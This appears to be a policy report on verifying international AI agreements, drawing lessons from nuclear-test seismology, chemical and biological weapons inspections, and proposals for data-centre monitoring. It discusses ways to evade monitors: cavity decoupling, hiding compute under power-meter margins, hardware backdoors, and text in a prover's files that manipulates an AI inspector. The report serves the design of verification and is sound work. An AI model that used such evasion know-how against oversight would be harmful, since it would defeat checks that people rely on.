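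Data from the Vela program indicated that only about 10 to 15 unexplained seismic events above magnitude 4.75 would occur in the Soviet Union each year, which helped the United States accept fewer on-site inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both governments more willing to compromise.

A simple example shows why the remaining gap mattered. Suppose there are twelve unexplained tremors in a year, inspectors choose which ones to visit at random, and they always recognise a test when they visit its site.

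| Secret tests among the twelve tremors | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 62% | 95% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but even three would create a serious risk of exposure for a state that needed several tests to develop a new weapon. No seismologist could say how much risk a government should accept, and Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about that question. The Soviets saw every inspection as an opportunity for Western spying.

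Kennedy still tried for a comprehensive test ban in July 1963. The only seismologist in the American delegation asked to meet Soviet colleagues and was told that they were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, and they finished the partial treaty within ten days of starting talks.

This episode is the best historical argument for starting verification research early. Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology did a lot to prevent a comprehensive ban, and seismology was only a few years away from being good enough. However, they also report that the US Senate would probably have rejected a comprehensive treaty even if the two leaders had agreed on a number, so better tools would not have removed every obstacle. Vela could also hardly have started much earlier, because the first contained underground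 test took place only in 1957.

### Cavity decoupling

Opponents of a ban also argued that a cheat could muffle the explosion. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the same bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. The pressure is then low enough for the rock to flex and spring back without breaking, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Seismologists call this cavity decoupling.

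Physicists at the RAND Corporation developed the theory in 1958, at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban. They calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might then look like a 1-kiloton one. The Berkner panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Small experiments with conventional explosives supported the basic idea but suggested a factor below 300.

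The physics was sound, and Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a ban, helped present it to the Soviets. They were furious and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat. One Soviet scientist suggested that a cavity might even make the signal stronger.

The engineering was much harder than the theory implied. In 1962 the Americans planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though they weren't trying to keep the project secret. Yet in March 1963 Romney was telling Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. As Daley observes, opponents of a test ban could assume that everything would go well for the cheat and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as decisive. Supporters stressed how hard cheating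 would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Seismology alone could not settle the dispute.

It was right to research methods of cheating even though the work helped the treaty's opponents, because a monitoring system that ignores a real method of cheating is worse than a delayed treaty. But the Americans publicised what cheating might achieve in theory several years before they knew what it would cost in practice. AI verification researchers could instead estimate the cost of an evasion method when they announce it.

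### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1973 two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left another expert meeting in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would never achieve much. Console (2025), who took part in the resulting work for Italy, describes in *The GSE Story* how the international disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to design a system for sharing seismic data. The group included scientists from NATO, the Soviet bloc and neutral countries. Their own governments and institutes paid the costs, so there was no central budget.

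The group ran three large technical tests:

- In 1984, stations sent short summaries of the signals they had detected, mainly over the telegraph links that weather services used.
- In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia.
- From January 1995 they tried out a prototype of a single international data centre.

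The seismic monitoring tests mostly used natural earthquakes, so no country had to reveal anything about its weapons. They covered dull but necessary questions, such as what format the data should take and who should analyse it.

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban finally began in January 1994 and ended in 1996. Under their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, delegates had to take the group's work into account. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna say that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results. All three worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that did much of this research, and Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary, so they have reason to think well of it. But the treaty's seismic network closely resembles what the group had tested.

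The treaty text was finished twenty years after the group's first meeting, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, and 178 states have ratified it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. But it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in October 1999. The monitoring system still works, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

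Membership of the group did not limit what a country could do. The United States kept testing until 1992, and under President Reagan it took part while opposing a comprehensive ban. This made it easy for governments to join, but the group could also work for years without bringing a treaty any closer. Daley considers the group an imperfect model for AI because its work took two decades and depended on existing arms control institutions.

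The group also benefited from equipment that lasted. In 1968 ARPA agreed to pay for a large array of seismometers in south-eastern Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. In 2000 that station became the first of the treaty's 337 monitoring facilities to be certified.

### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The Joint Verification Experiment came after the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, although it is often treated as research that led to the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1974, agreeing to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both observed the limit from 1976, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990.

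A circular problem helped delay ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. To measure Soviet tests accurately from abroad, the Americans needed to calibrate their instruments with data from Soviet tests of known size. The treaty provided for both sides to exchange such data, but only once it was ratified, and the Senate hesitated to ratify it because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. Edward Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty, calls it bizarre that both countries accepted the limit without the checks that everyone thought essential (Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*).

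Calibration mattered because seismic waves fade more under the Nevada test site than under the Soviet one. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger from abroad than the same explosion in Nevada. The United States had known about the problem since 1965, when a formula based on Nevada put the yield of an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. Yet according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the United States applied only about half the correction that the data suggested. For most of the 1980s, it then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations that were probably errors in its own yield estimates.

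Reagan wanted to use a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and they estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviets had worried that this would let the Americans spy on their weapons, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported, but they dropped their objections. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try CORRTEX on one test in each country, with each side covering its part of the work. The Soviets measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

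The Nevada result was awkward for Washington. CORRTEX, the method it preferred, gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have meant that the US had exceeded the limit. Readings from distant Soviet seismic stations, a method Washington distrusted, gave 140. The difference was within CORRTEX's expected error. The US government said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so 95% of readings for a 140-kiloton explosion should fall between about 108 and 182 kilotons.

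Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismology could have measured the yield of nuclear tests accurately enough all along. Seismologists could estimate yield from three kinds of wave. Combining n independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of K, gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n). If each of the three estimates is accurate to within a factor of 2, combining them reduces the error to a factor of about 1.5, and calibration would have reduced it further. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

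A former Pentagon official explained that some people in the government wanted to use CORRTEX because of its limitations. It works only when the tester announces the explosion in advance, so it is useless for policing a total ban. The longer the two sides spent on it, the easier it was to put off demands for such a ban. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group that favoured a ban, so neither was neutral, but the official's account supports their argument.

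Ifft is more positive, reporting that both sides were satisfied with the experiment and became more confident that they could verify the treaty. Many participants also valued working closely with former enemies. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, a little over two years later. The experiment probably helped ratification, because it gave sceptics in Washington a verification method they had asked for. But the Cold War was ending by then, and Gorbachev was unusually open to inspections, so ratification might have gone ahead with ordinary seismology alone.

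The United States remained free to test up to 150 kilotons throughout, and it carried out about 220 underground explosions between 1976 and ratification. It never used its new rights to measure a Soviet test on site, because the last Soviet test took place in October 1990, before the treaty came into force.

### Britain's inspections and its work with Norway

Chemical weapons inspectors have to enter factories and military bases, whereas seismometers can sit in another country, so the inspectors' problem is more like that of checking a data centre. Milton mentions that Britain held a series of mock inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988–1990 to find out whether a site could prove its compliance without revealing its secrets. The government paid for these inspections, and the main expense was presumably staff time.

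The exercises helped to develop procedures that negotiators came to call managed access. The host may cover equipment, switch off computer screens or limit inspectors to a few rooms chosen at random, but it must then address their concerns in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997, includes these procedures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that under the convention one state can demand an inspection of another at very short notice, and the other cannot refuse. No state asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The rules Britain practised for may have deterred cheating, but they have not been used in a real inspection of this kind.

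Britain gave up little freedom by holding practice exercises, because it had abandoned its chemical weapons in the 1950s and had no programme to restrain. Negotiations on the convention were also well under way, which gave the exercises a clear purpose and an audience.

In 2007 Britain began a more speculative project with Norway to study how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state, Britain played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. They also designed an "information barrier", a detector that measures radiation from a sealed container but shows only a green or a red light.

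Both sides must trust such a device. The host fears that it will record secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. Building it together helped but did not fully solve the problem. Seals and cameras could show that nobody had swapped the object after the process started, but they could not prove that it was a real warhead to begin with.

No treaty on dismantling warheads has followed in the 19 years since the project began. Britain continued the work with Norway, Sweden and the United States, and the four countries held a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017. In 2021, Britain nevertheless announced that it would raise the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260.

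### The biological weapons protocol

The work on biological weapons shows that technical study may achieve little. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a huge secret programme anyway, which other countries learned about from defectors.

In 1991, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked government experts to study how compliance might be verified. The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite images to on-site inspections. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. On that basis, the members began negotiating a protocol in 1995. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

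Wasil and colleagues attribute an American rejection of biological weapons verification to worries about proprietary information. Daley adds disputes over defensive research and export controls, which were harder to settle because vaccine plants resemble weapons plants. The United States also said that the protocol would not catch cheaters. One could believe that the draft was both too intrusive and too weak, because inspections would have exposed honest companies' proprietary information, while a competent cheater could have cleaned up before the inspectors arrived.

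The convention already bound all its members, so the research did not change their obligations. The research produced a list of tools, but no combination of them that was both informative enough and safe enough for the United States. More than thirty years after the study, the convention still has no verification system.

### How far the record applies to AI

| Work | Dates | Agreement that followed | Time from start of work | Limits on the funders meanwhile |
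|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts | 1958 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963, without underground tests | 5 years | Voluntary pause in testing, 1958–61 |
| Project Vela | From 1959 | Comprehensive ban, 1996, not in force | 37 years | The same pause; later treaties on testing |
| Group of Scientific Experts | From 1976 | Comprehensive ban, 1996, not in force | 20 years | None from the group itself |
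| Joint Verification Experiment | 1988 | Threshold treaty of 1974 in force, 1990 | 2 years | 150-kiloton limit, since 1976 |
| British practice inspections | 1988–90 | Chemical Weapons Convention, signed 1993 | About 5 years | None from the exercises |
| UK–Norway warhead work | From 2007 | None | – | None |
| Biological weapons study | 1992–93 | None; protocol talks collapsed in 2001 | – | Existing ban on the weapons |

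In the two cases where an agreement that used the research came into force, governments were already negotiating or had signed a treaty when the research began. Where they started research when no agreement was near, they waited decades or are still waiting. Negotiators in the 1990s used a lot of the early research, but these cases give no reason to expect that good tools alone will bring about an agreement.

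Seven cases are too few for any statistics, and they are not independent. Four of them concern nuclear testing, and the same people often worked on more than one. Romney, for example, worked on both the 1959 talks and the 1974 threshold treaty. These are also the cases that people remember, mostly because they led to something or failed spectacularly. Other programmes may well have produced nothing and left little trace, so the true record is probably worse than the one in the table.

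AI differs from nuclear testing in ways that make verification both easier and harder. A large training run lasts for months, which gives a verifier far more time than an explosion does. But a monitor inside a data centre could reveal a great deal about a country, while a seismometer abroad detects little more than ground movement. This intrusiveness makes AI more like chemical and biological weapons, where the attempt at verification succeeded for the former and failed for the latter. A government choosing a precedent should therefore pay more attention to Britain's cheap practice inspections than to the more famous and far more expensive Vela programme.

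By the late 1960s, seismologists could do what Washington had wanted in 1963. Because rock does not change, their methods still worked when serious negotiations began in 1994, and diplomats then finished a treaty in less than three years. AI verification research might help governments start as quickly, but if the political opening took 25 years to arrive, researchers would have to rebuild most of their tools several times as AI changed, before anyone used them.

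## Choosing what the research should make checkable

A government that funds verification research can start by choosing a claim that a future agreement might contain, such as "this site runs only inference", and paying engineers to make it checkable. Alternatively, it can start by paying for general tools, such as trustworthy records of what a data centre's chips have done, before anyone has agreed on a claim.

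Starting from a claim gives engineers a clear target, but diplomats may later want to verify a different claim. The CORRTEX cable, for example, suited a limit on the size of nuclear tests but not a total ban. General tools should adapt better to such changes. However, a tool that can support any rule will probably collect more information than a particular rule requires, which gives the prover a reason to refuse it. It is also hard to tell when a project without a definite goal has failed.

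Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can support several claims and others only one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Cankaya wants records detailed enough to identify every piece of AI work the chips do, so that a verifier could check compliance with almost any rule, including rules that nobody has thought of yet. A record of only the total number of operations in each training run would reveal little about whether a state was running only approved models. Cankaya asks readers whether this approach tries to do too much.

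The two approaches overlap more than they seem to. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, point out that most rules on AI leave the verifier with the same problem, which is finding out what models, data and code the prover used. They divide the job into four tasks:

- confirm that the prover really did the work it declared
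- confirm that this work complies with the rule
- confirm that declared sites did no other large-scale work
- confirm that no undeclared site is large enough to matter

Some claims need only some of these:

| Claim | Declared work is accurate | Declared work complies | No other work at declared sites | No undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model passed the agreed tests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
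| This site runs only inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No undeclared large site exists | No | No | No | Yes |
| This state has declared every training run above the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Verifying the last claim, the rule from the running example, requires all four tasks, even though the rule looks modest. A rational cheater will exploit the task where detection is least likely, so Baker and colleagues treat a scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest task.

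A sensible compromise is to fund the record-keeping and rechecking that most claims depend on, but require each team to demonstrate its tool on one specific claim. "This model passed the agreed tests" is a good first claim because it is narrow and some ordinary customers want similar proof about the models they pay for.

### The six-layer scheme

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and grouped the available methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if it worked fully, could do all four tasks without the other layers.

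| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they run | A hostile state may be able to break them |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters track power and other signals, and trusted computers re-run samples of the work | Measurements are imprecise |
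| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the prover's help | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Several layers are useful because one can catch a breach that another misses. If six fully independent layers each had an even chance of exposing a breach, together they would expose it 98% of the time. But Baker and colleagues describe the layers only as "largely independent", and a government that can defeat the security of its own chips may also be good at keeping its engineers quiet. The layers can also strengthen each other, since somebody who tampers with a chip usually needs help from colleagues, who may reveal it.

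The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would need many people to keep quiet. As AI takes over more of the research, such projects may need fewer people. Physical inspections need no new technology either, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Research money is therefore more useful for the technical layers, most of which engineers have yet to build or test properly.

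### Power meters and other sensors

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a site's electricity use limits how much computing it could have done. A verifier can put a meter on the supply cable, outside any chip or software that the prover controls, and compare the reading with the energy the declared work should have used. A reading much higher than that suggests undeclared work.

The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the numbers it is multiplying, the format in which it stores them and the voltage at which it runs. A meter on the cable measures none of these, so the same reading is consistent with quite different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the declared machines could do at full capacity over the same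 period. This share, called β, grows with the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work needs, and shrinks if hidden operations must use more energy.

The paper found that β could be as high as 1.16 on Nvidia A100 chips in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind used to measure capacity. The worst case combines every assumption that favours the cheat, which a real cheat might not achieve, but the paper also found a way of running the chips that would hide at least 0.41. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under known conditions, β falls to 0.059 with the tightest restrictions considered.

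At a site that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at full capacity, a β of 0.41 would mean that power readings could not exclude a hidden training run that reached 10²⁶ operations in about eight months. With a β of 0.059, the same run would take more than four and a half years. A meter is weak evidence alone but quite useful alongside recomputation. The calculation assumes a perfect meter, however, and the A100 is no longer a leading chip.

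Meters show when a site is busy, and more sensitive instruments may reveal much more. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which observers reconstructed a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A verifier's sensor might therefore leak trade secrets even if it cannot bound the amount of computing very well.

The next step is to repeat the measurements on current chips and test other signals, such as heat and sound. Baker and colleagues also want better models of how much power a given workload should use. Precise monitoring may require millions of sensors, one per chip. One sensor per rack would cost far less but leave larger margins of error.

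### Attestation by chips

With attestation, the chip itself produces the evidence. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and a feature called secure boot, which stops the chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software records what the chip runs and uses the key to sign certificates. One certificate might state that a particular model came from particular training code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, protects data while the chip processes it. A verifier could use it to run secret tests on the prover's secret model without either side seeing the other's material.

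If it works, this method is the most precise available, and the verifier learns only what the certificate states. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing. But such features have a mixed record against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD products of this kind.

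Engineers often cannot repair a hardware fault after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A rival might also suspect that the manufacturer had planted a weakness. Cankaya notes that researchers have shown how to plant one during fabrication that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

Harack and colleagues see a chance of rapid progress with the confidential computing features that leading chips already have, though they expect new features to take several years. But Cankaya advises the field to largely give up on processors that two rival states could both trust. The best thing for a government to fund next is therefore a serious attempt by skilled attackers to break the existing features. This would cost far less than replacing the chips, and the government would learn whether it could rely on attestation against a rival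 state or only against careless companies.

### Network taps and recomputation

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Sending the copy to a foreign government would be unacceptable, so the tap instead sends a cryptographic commitment, a short string (or hash) calculated from the data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, and any change to the data would produce a different hash. The prover keeps the data, and if the verifier later asks for part of it, the verifier can detect any substitution by comparing hashes.

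The two states would still have to agree on who makes the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway in which processors from both sides calculate the hashes and check each other's results, so neither state has to trust the other's chips. The gateway supplies only raw evidence, so somebody must then check whether the recorded work was what the prover declared and whether it complied with the rule.

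In recomputation, the verifier picks some of the recorded work, and a trusted computer repeats it from the same inputs. If the prover claims that a certain model gave a certain answer, running that model again should give the same answer.

In practice, rerunning the same computation may give a slightly different result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and chips that add a long list in a different order can end up with different final digits. Small mismatches could cause disputes between honest states and give a dishonest one room to hide information. Cankaya thinks the problem is solvable if the prover logs the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. In a proof of concept, Cankaya exactly reproduced the output of a 4-billion-parameter model, but leading models are far larger, and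 the program was not built for speed.

Tapping network cables is routine. Germany's main stock exchange operator used 60 devices to tap and record the traffic at its Frankfurt site. But the cables between AI chips carry much more data than those connecting the chips to the outside world, and Baker and colleagues say that tapping all of this internal traffic would require redesigning cutting-edge equipment. Governments could usefully fund measurements of what flows in and out of an AI data centre, simple taps without reprogrammable software, and small clusters of trusted computers to do the rechecking. Amodo is already building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation.

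Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs, might eventually replace the trusted computers. They are very slow for AI. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens (fragments of text). That may still be fast enough if the verifier checks only a small sample.

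### Memory wiping

A verifier sometimes needs to know that a machine holds no unauthorized data, for example before a site switches from training to inference. Deleting files doesn't prove this, because the prover could have kept a copy elsewhere in the machine.

The alternative is to fill the memory completely. The verifier sends the machine incompressible random data until its known capacity is full, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data. A machine that had kept a hidden model would not have room for all the data, so it would have to fetch the missing pieces from somewhere else. The verifier can detect the resulting delay by timing the answers, or prevent the fetching by disconnecting the machine from others during the test.

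Proof that a machine's memory has been wiped reveals nothing about what the memory used to contain, which makes it unusually easy for a prover to accept. However, it shows only that the machine was clean at one moment, not what the prover did before or afterwards. Cankaya expects wiping the main memory of a group of AI servers to take tens of minutes, and wiping their storage drives to take hours.

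Amodo has run early experiments, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing alone. The next steps are to measure those delays on real equipment and to pay a red team to look for leftover storage that the test misses. Both seem cheap for this field.

### AI inspectors

Checking some rules requires judgement. A computer can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a long series of requests amounts to help with a cyberattack is much harder. A human inspector who read the requests would remember the secrets in them. IFP lists an alternative in which an AI inspector reads the sensitive material, answers only the agreed question and then has its memory erased.

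Cankaya describes two early examples. Hausenloy and Li set up Anthropic's Claude to read measurements from chips and judge whether the chips were training or running a model, and roughly how large the model was. In the second, *Agentic Witnessing*, an AI auditor reads private files but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

Restricting each answer to one of four options limits how much information can leak. Each answer conveys at most two bits, so 10,000 answers convey at most 2,500 bytes. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of billions of bytes, so nobody could steal a model this way in any reasonable time. But 2,500 bytes is enough to reveal when a military project started or which site it uses, and Daley's warning about a long series of harmless-looking answers applies here too. The two states would therefore have to restrict the questions as well as the answers.

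They would also have to trust the inspector. Text in the prover's files might manipulate it, and the prover might fear that the inspector's builder had given it a second, hidden purpose. Harack and colleagues suggest that open tests, which both sides can read, might help to establish what a secret test actually checks. AI models' general abilities are improving without help from verification funders, so the funders should spend their money on finding out how easily an inspector can be fooled and on proving that the erasure worked.

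### How the parts fit together in one data centre

Cankaya's overview combines most of these methods. Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre.

1. The question arrives through a cable with a tap on it, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap turns all the traffic into hashes without interpreting any of it.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same ones. The prover recalculates them to make sure that the tap is not sending anything else.
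3. The prover stores the traffic and writes a list of what each part of it contains.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and sends the choice through a one-way link to a sealed audit room inside the data centre. The prover supplies the matching data.
5. At least three separate computer systems in the room, one each from the prover, the verifier and a third party, check the data against the hashes and re-run the question.
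6. Inspection software, perhaps an AI inspector, judges whether the work followed the rules.
7. If the systems agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation starts.

In this design, the two states never have to trust the same chip. The only parts both must inspect and trust are simple, such as the splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together. The prover's confidential data never leaves its building. To avoid exposure, the prover has to beat the system every time, because the verifier needs to succeed only once.

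Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets for a system nobody has built. The design relies heavily on guards, cameras and inspections to stop information from getting around the taps, and Cankaya calls the draft's threat analysis under-developed.

The design also suits inference better than training. During inference, questions and answers are small and pass through the outside cable, but during training, chips inside the site exchange enormous amounts of data. To monitor a training run, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the entire cluster or tap the much faster internal cables. The states in the running example care most about training, so they would need one of these harder options.

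### How many records to recheck

Rechecking everything would require about as much computing as the original work. Fortunately, a small random sample goes a long way. If a share f of the recorded segments breaks the rule and the verifier rechecks n of them at random, the chance that all n are innocent is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

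| Segments rechecked | Chance of detection if 1% break the rule | If 0.1% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The chance of detection does not depend on the size of the full record, so 300 checks work as well for a billion segments as for a million. If a prover disguised a training run as inference and the run made up 10% of the record, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of finding part of it.

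Sampling works well for enforcing limits on large-scale activity, but poorly for enforcing a ban on something dangerous in small amounts. Cankaya uses the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, 1% of which is 170 million. Suppose only 1,000 requests in a day were for something forbidden, such as help with a biological weapon. With 300 checks, the verifier would have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of finding one, and it would need roughly 51 million checks to raise that chance to 95%.

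The formula also assumes that the prover cannot predict which segments the verifier will choose, so the prover has to submit the hashes before the verifier chooses. And it assumes that rechecking a segment always reveals any violation in it. If rechecks miss half of these violations, the 95% falls to 78%.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If technical faults make one in 1,000 honest segments fail its recheck, a verifier who makes 300 checks a day will get at least one false alarm on 26% of days, or about 95 days a year. Cankaya worries that a cheat could pass off violations as faults, and that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. Before the agreement starts, the two sides would need to measure the normal fault rate and settle how to investigate a mismatch.

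By far the most important assumption is that the record is complete. Checks on the record cannot find work that was never entered in it, so the 95% chance of detection applies only to cheating that left evidence there. At a declared site, taps and power meters can limit how much work goes unrecorded, but even in the best case in Kimpson and colleagues' results, hidden work could still equal about 6% of capacity.

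### Finding undeclared sites

None of this helps with a data centre the verifier does not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones or controlling the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect detection of hidden sites to fail first as violations require less computing.

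Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment, and may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The illustrative training run that needed 29,000 chips would use 29 megawatts, well above that limit. But if better algorithms cut the requirement to 3,600 chips in three years, as in the earlier example, the site would use under 4 megawatts and might look like an ordinary industrial building.

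Electricity records could help reveal hidden data centres, because a data centre has to get its power from somewhere. But a state may not want to give a rival a map of its grid. Harack and colleagues would like researchers to work on the open question of how a state could show that its grid supplies no hidden data centres without revealing the grid itself, and how the verifier could test this against its own intelligence without revealing that intelligence.

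In chip accounting, inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, then revisit a random sample to check that the chips were still there. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for buildings, partly because so few companies make the chips. TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. The prover has to reveal where its chips are and who owns them. Baker and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

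The chips that already exist are the main difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry:

| Leading AI chips worldwide | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 million |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has identified | About 3 million (15%) |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China but not to a company | 1.12 million |
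| Other owners, including unknown ones | 3.36 million |

One per cent of the chips in the last row would be enough for the 29,000-chip training run. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better. Still, a state's declaration could omit many chips without anyone outside the state noticing.

Chip accounting needs record-keeping and inspections more than new science. Before any agreement exists, governments could pay for a registry of chip sales and locations, identification marks that are hard to copy, and analysts to trace chips already in use.

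### The most urgent gaps

Harack and colleagues list seven research priorities. They emphasise testing whether confidential computing can survive very sophisticated attacks, building hardware that commits to network traffic, and planning a neutral data centre where two rivals could run sensitive checks without either seeing the other's data. They aren't certain that such a data centre is feasible. The other priorities are inspecting and continuously monitoring hardware, verifying how chips were made, checking movable data centres whose locations armed forces want to keep secret, and extending checks from models to training data, code and individual answers. They estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider and more robust coverage would take one to three years of intense work.

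Later research changes this list. Kimpson and colleagues' results make recomputation more urgent, because power meters achieve so little without it. Cankaya would replace the neutral data centre with audit rooms at each site, so data would stay on site but could leak from more places. Both designs need trusted computers for rechecking, so a government can fund those now and let negotiators decide where to put them. Cankaya also says the engineering problem most ready to start on is building a hard-wired device that removes hidden signals from network traffic.

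Koopmanschap and Barten's case for giving more attention to hidden sites is stronger than it first looks, because declared sites have a crude substitute for good verification tools. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify well enough, and inspectors would then make sure the chips stayed off. This would be expensive but would work, though only at data centres that inspectors had found.

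Intelligence agencies already look for such sites, so a civilian research budget may add little to the satellite work. It could add more to chip accounting, which is also the most urgent work because each year of delay adds another year's production that somebody will have to trace afterwards, if they can. A year's delay in developing network taps only means that the taps arrive a year later.

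## Choosing agencies and forms of funding in the United States

No US agency has the job of building tools to verify an AI agreement. CAISI tests models and DARPA funds military research, and either could take the work on, but nobody has publicly told them to. IFP has the most complete plan for getting this work done, but nearly all of it is still a proposal.

### What CAISI does and what it can afford

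CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. As part of its testing work, CAISI partnered with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark Scale published in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem should help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. Expertise in testing is useful for a rule that refers to a test, but designing a network tap or a tamper-evident casing takes people with other skills.

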